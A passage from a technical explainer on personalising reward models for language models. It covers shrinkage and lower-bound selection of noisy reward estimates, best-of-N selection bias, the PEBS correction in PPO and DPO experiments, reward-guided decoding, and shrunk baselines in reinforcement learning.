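But this doesn't measure how well reward models adapt to a user, because in the main test the models didn't receive the user's history and could only judge which response people would generally prefer. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to overlap between what individual users want and what people generally want. The rejected responses were also somewhat worse in general, scoring about 4.3 to 4.6 for helpfulness, while the chosen ones scored at least 4.9. Because the benchmark has one question per user, it also can't show how estimates improve as a user gives more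 feedback.

### Choosing the highest score

Errors in reward estimates matter more when someone selects the highest estimate. That estimate is usually high partly because the true value is high and partly because its error is positive. Suppose 100 segments have 20 comparisons each, and their true log-odds have the mean of 0.51 and variance of 0.108 used earlier. The highest estimate will be around 1.90, which corresponds to an 87% preference for direct answers. The true value for that segment will average only 1.00, or 73%.

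Shrinkage corrects this overestimate. With 20 comparisons, the segment's own estimate gets a weight of 0.35 and the mean gets the rest, so shrinking 1.90 toward the mean of 0.51 gives 1.00. If the shared prior is correct, a shrunk estimate is right on average, even for a segment selected for its high estimate. Shrinkage doesn't change which segment ranks first, because every estimate shrinks by the same fraction toward the same mean.

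Shrinkage can change the ranking of segments when some have more comparisons than others. Suppose a builder wants to try a more direct style in whichever of the six segments likes it most. Shrinkage moves first place from segment 6, which has 10 comparisons, to segment 1, which has 400. There is still about a one in four chance that segment 6 has the stronger preference. To stay first after shrinkage, segment 6 would have needed a raw estimate of about 2.2, or nine of its ten comparisons favoring the direct style.

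Shrinking rewards toward unequal targets can also change a ranking. A segment's reward for each response shrinks toward the shared reward for that response, so stronger pooling could put A back ahead of B for the five raters who all chose B. Applying a positive slope and an offset to one rater's rewards, as PEBS does, can't reorder the responses.

Developers face the same selection problem in best-of-N sampling, where they draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Drawing more responses can make the result worse if bad responses have the noisiest scores. Suppose 90% of responses have accurate scores and true rewards that average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 10% are strange responses with a true reward of −1 and scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 2. The average true reward of the selected response is −0.1 with one candidate and about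 0.4 with ten. With 100 candidates it falls to about −0.4, because a strange response usually gets a very high score by luck. Shrinking each score according to its noise would largely prevent this.

*Test-Time Personalization* (2026) reports such a decline on LaMP-4, a benchmark of personalised writing. One version of its reward model read only the last token's representation instead of combining all tokens, and it selected worse responses as the number of candidates grew. The paper attributes this to a reward that ran opposite to users' true preferences on many prompts. This kind of error comes from the reward model's design, so shrinking the estimates to account for noise wouldn't fix it.

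### Selecting by a lower bound

Pessimism is another way to avoid overestimates. It subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each score and selects the highest lower bound, whereas shrinkage moves noisy scores toward a shared value. The table compares the two methods on the six segments and a new one. The bounds are the lower ends of 95% intervals.

| Segment | Comparisons | Own estimate | Shrunk estimate | Lower bound, own data | Lower bound after shrinkage |
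|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 20 | −0.40 | 0.19 | −1.28 | −0.37 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| New | 0 | – | 0.51 | No finite bound | −0.22 |

Shrunk estimates and lower bounds based on each segment's own data both put segment 1 first, but they treat rare cases differently. Shrinkage gives the new segment 0.51, the score of an average segment, while the lower bound would rule it out. Segment 6 ranks second by its shrunk estimate and fourth by its lower bound.

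The choice between a shrunken estimate and a lower bound depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a reward model was trained on very few responses that recommend a drug dose. Shrinkage would give a new one a roughly average score, but a developer may prefer a low score until more evidence is available. If the choice is between two harmless writing styles, the same caution would steer users in segments with little feedback toward styles the majority has already rated. A lower bound is also too low by design, so nobody should report it as an estimate of what a group wants.

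Taking the lower bound after shrinkage combines shrinkage with pessimism. The shared prior reduces the noise, and the lower bound penalises the uncertainty that remains. Like shrinkage toward one mean, pessimism changes the ranking of candidate responses only if their standard errors differ, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the order unchanged.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, tested pessimism in best-of-N sampling. They fitted a linear reward to 42,306 PRISM comparisons, split between training and tuning. Their model multiplies the reward gap by the rater's reliability, which depends on characteristics such as age and experience with language models. This reliability resembles the factor c_j for noisy raters, except that raters with the same characteristics share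 one value.

They then generated 128 responses to each of 805 prompts and compared ordinary with pessimistic selection. Another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, judged the selected responses.

| Candidates | Highest reward | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism also did better in most of the comparisons where Liu and colleagues added other penalties to the selection rule, bringing its total to 17 out of 20. The comparisons aren't independent, though, because they use the same prompts and reward model. The results also have no standard errors, and no people judged the responses. Under both rules, scores fell by about 50 points between 40 and 128 candidates, as one would expect if selection increasingly favoured overestimates, and pessimism recovered only about 5 of those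 points.

The reliability model is seriously flawed for minority preferences because it assumes that everyone shares one reward and that raters differ only in how reliably they follow it. If a group consistently wants the opposite of what the majority wants, its best-fitting reliability is negative. The model then treats the group's choices as irrational or adversarial and counts its comparisons as evidence *for* the majority's preferences. Subtracting a standard error afterwards doesn't correct this, because the standard error comes from the same model.

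A builder can also calculate a lower bound on how much each response's reward exceeds that of a common reference response to the same prompt. This leaves out the uncertainty that applies to every response to that prompt, which can't affect which one is best.

### Training language models on corrected rewards

Policy training uses the size of rewards as well as their order, so PEBS can affect it. Raj pre-registered a small test with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. He trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on PRISM using rewards from a Skywork model, with and without the PEBS correction. The run with uncorrected rewards collapsed once the language model had moved a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point, while the corrected run did not. A separate judge scored the corrected run 2.16 points higher, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

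Raj doesn't report how many training runs this test used, and reinforcement learning runs can vary a lot. The cause of the result is also unclear, because multiplying every reward by a constant below 1 has the same effect on the training objective as strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A control run with one such constant for all raters would show whether correcting for individual raters made a difference.

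In another experiment, Raj used the corrected rewards to relabel PRISM's preference pairs, then trained new language models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which doesn't need a separate reward model during training. Accuracy on users outside the training data rose by 8.81 percentage points for Llama-3-8B in a single run. For Mistral-7B, it rose in all seven runs, by an average of 12.90 points (95% interval 11.97 to 13.82).

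These gains are large, but Raj doesn't name the baseline for them, and the interval covers variation between training runs rather than between samples of users. Also, if both responses in a pair get the same rater's correction, PEBS can reorder them only when the rater's slope is negative, and only one of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a negative slope after shrinkage. In that case, relabelling with uncorrected rewards should produce almost the same labels, and perhaps the same gain. The result is weak evidence for shrinkage until someone runs that comparison.

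### Reward accuracy and the resulting behaviour

Even a real improvement in a reward model may not change what a language model writes. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies reward-guided decoding, which adds a multiple of the reward to the language model's score for each possible next token. This lets developers personalise responses without training a language model for every user.

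On Reddit summaries, Kendall's rank correlation between a reward model's pair accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score that guides the writing was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. On PRISM it was between 0.17 and 0.29. If the correlation is 0.31 and two methods are picked at random, the one with the more accurate reward model also has the more accurate combined score about 65% of the time. At 0.08, this happens 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

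LoRe, which uses a few weights on shared features, ranked 83% of the summary pairs correctly on its own and 81% as part of the combined score. A method with a separate small network for each user ranked 77% correctly on its own but only 50% to 55% as part of the combined score. The language model without any reward ranked 62% to 65% correctly, so adding the reward from the separate networks made its ranking worse.

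The summary correlations are based on at most eight methods. For eight unrelated pairs of numbers, this rank correlation has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the true relationship could be absent or fairly strong. Reward-guided decoding is also demanding because the reward model has to score unfinished responses, while ordinary Bradley–Terry training uses only finished ones. The correlation may be stronger in best-of-N sampling or PPO. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark predicts results in both settings better than earlier benchmarks do, but they judged those results by the same kind of personal wish list that defines the benchmark.

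Rezk and colleagues also generated titles for researchers' abstracts and compared them with the titles the researchers had written. Reward models whose accuracies differed by 20 points led to titles of almost identical quality. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, putting relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt beat the best reward-based method by about 3 points on a measure of word overlap. Developers who personalise responses should therefore include this simpler method in their comparisons and evaluate finished responses, preferably with members of the sparse segments as judges.

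### Shrinking the average reward for each prompt

Reinforcement learning also uses shrinkage without changing the reward model. For each prompt, the algorithm generates several responses and compares each reward with a baseline, usually the average reward for that prompt. Training then makes responses above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely. With only a few responses per prompt, the average is noisy, which makes the updates noisy too.

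Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, treat the prompts as segments. Their baseline is

(1 − λ) × average for the prompt + λ × average for the other prompts

where λ is close to v/(s + v), v is the sampling variance of a prompt's average and s is the variance of the true averages between prompts. This is the familiar shrinkage formula, with 1 − λ as the weight ω.

For example, a batch might contain 64 mathematics problems with four answers each, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The algorithm evaluates each answer using the average of the other three answers to the same problem. If the model's success rate averages 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points between problems, then v = 0.053, s = 0.09 and λ = 0.37. When the other three answers are all wrong, the usual baseline is 0 and the shrunk one is 0.18, so a correct fourth answer exceeds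 the shrunk baseline by 0.82 instead of 1.

A baseline that is wrong for a particular problem doesn't bias the training. The update for a response y is (reward − baseline) × ∇ log π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the language model produces it. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on y, its expected contribution is

baseline × Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = baseline × ∇ Σ π(y) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. That is why Zeng and colleagues leave the response under evaluation out of both averages. They report less noisy updates and better results in mathematics than with the usual baseline. EBPO, a 2026 method by Han, Zhou and colleagues, also shrinks the baselines for individual prompts, according to Raj.

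Both methods were designed for tasks with checkable answers, where the reward is correct by construction. With a learned reward model, a shrunk baseline would still make the updates less noisy, but it would not change their average direction. So if the reward model scores a sparse segment's preferred responses too low, training will still make those responses less likely.
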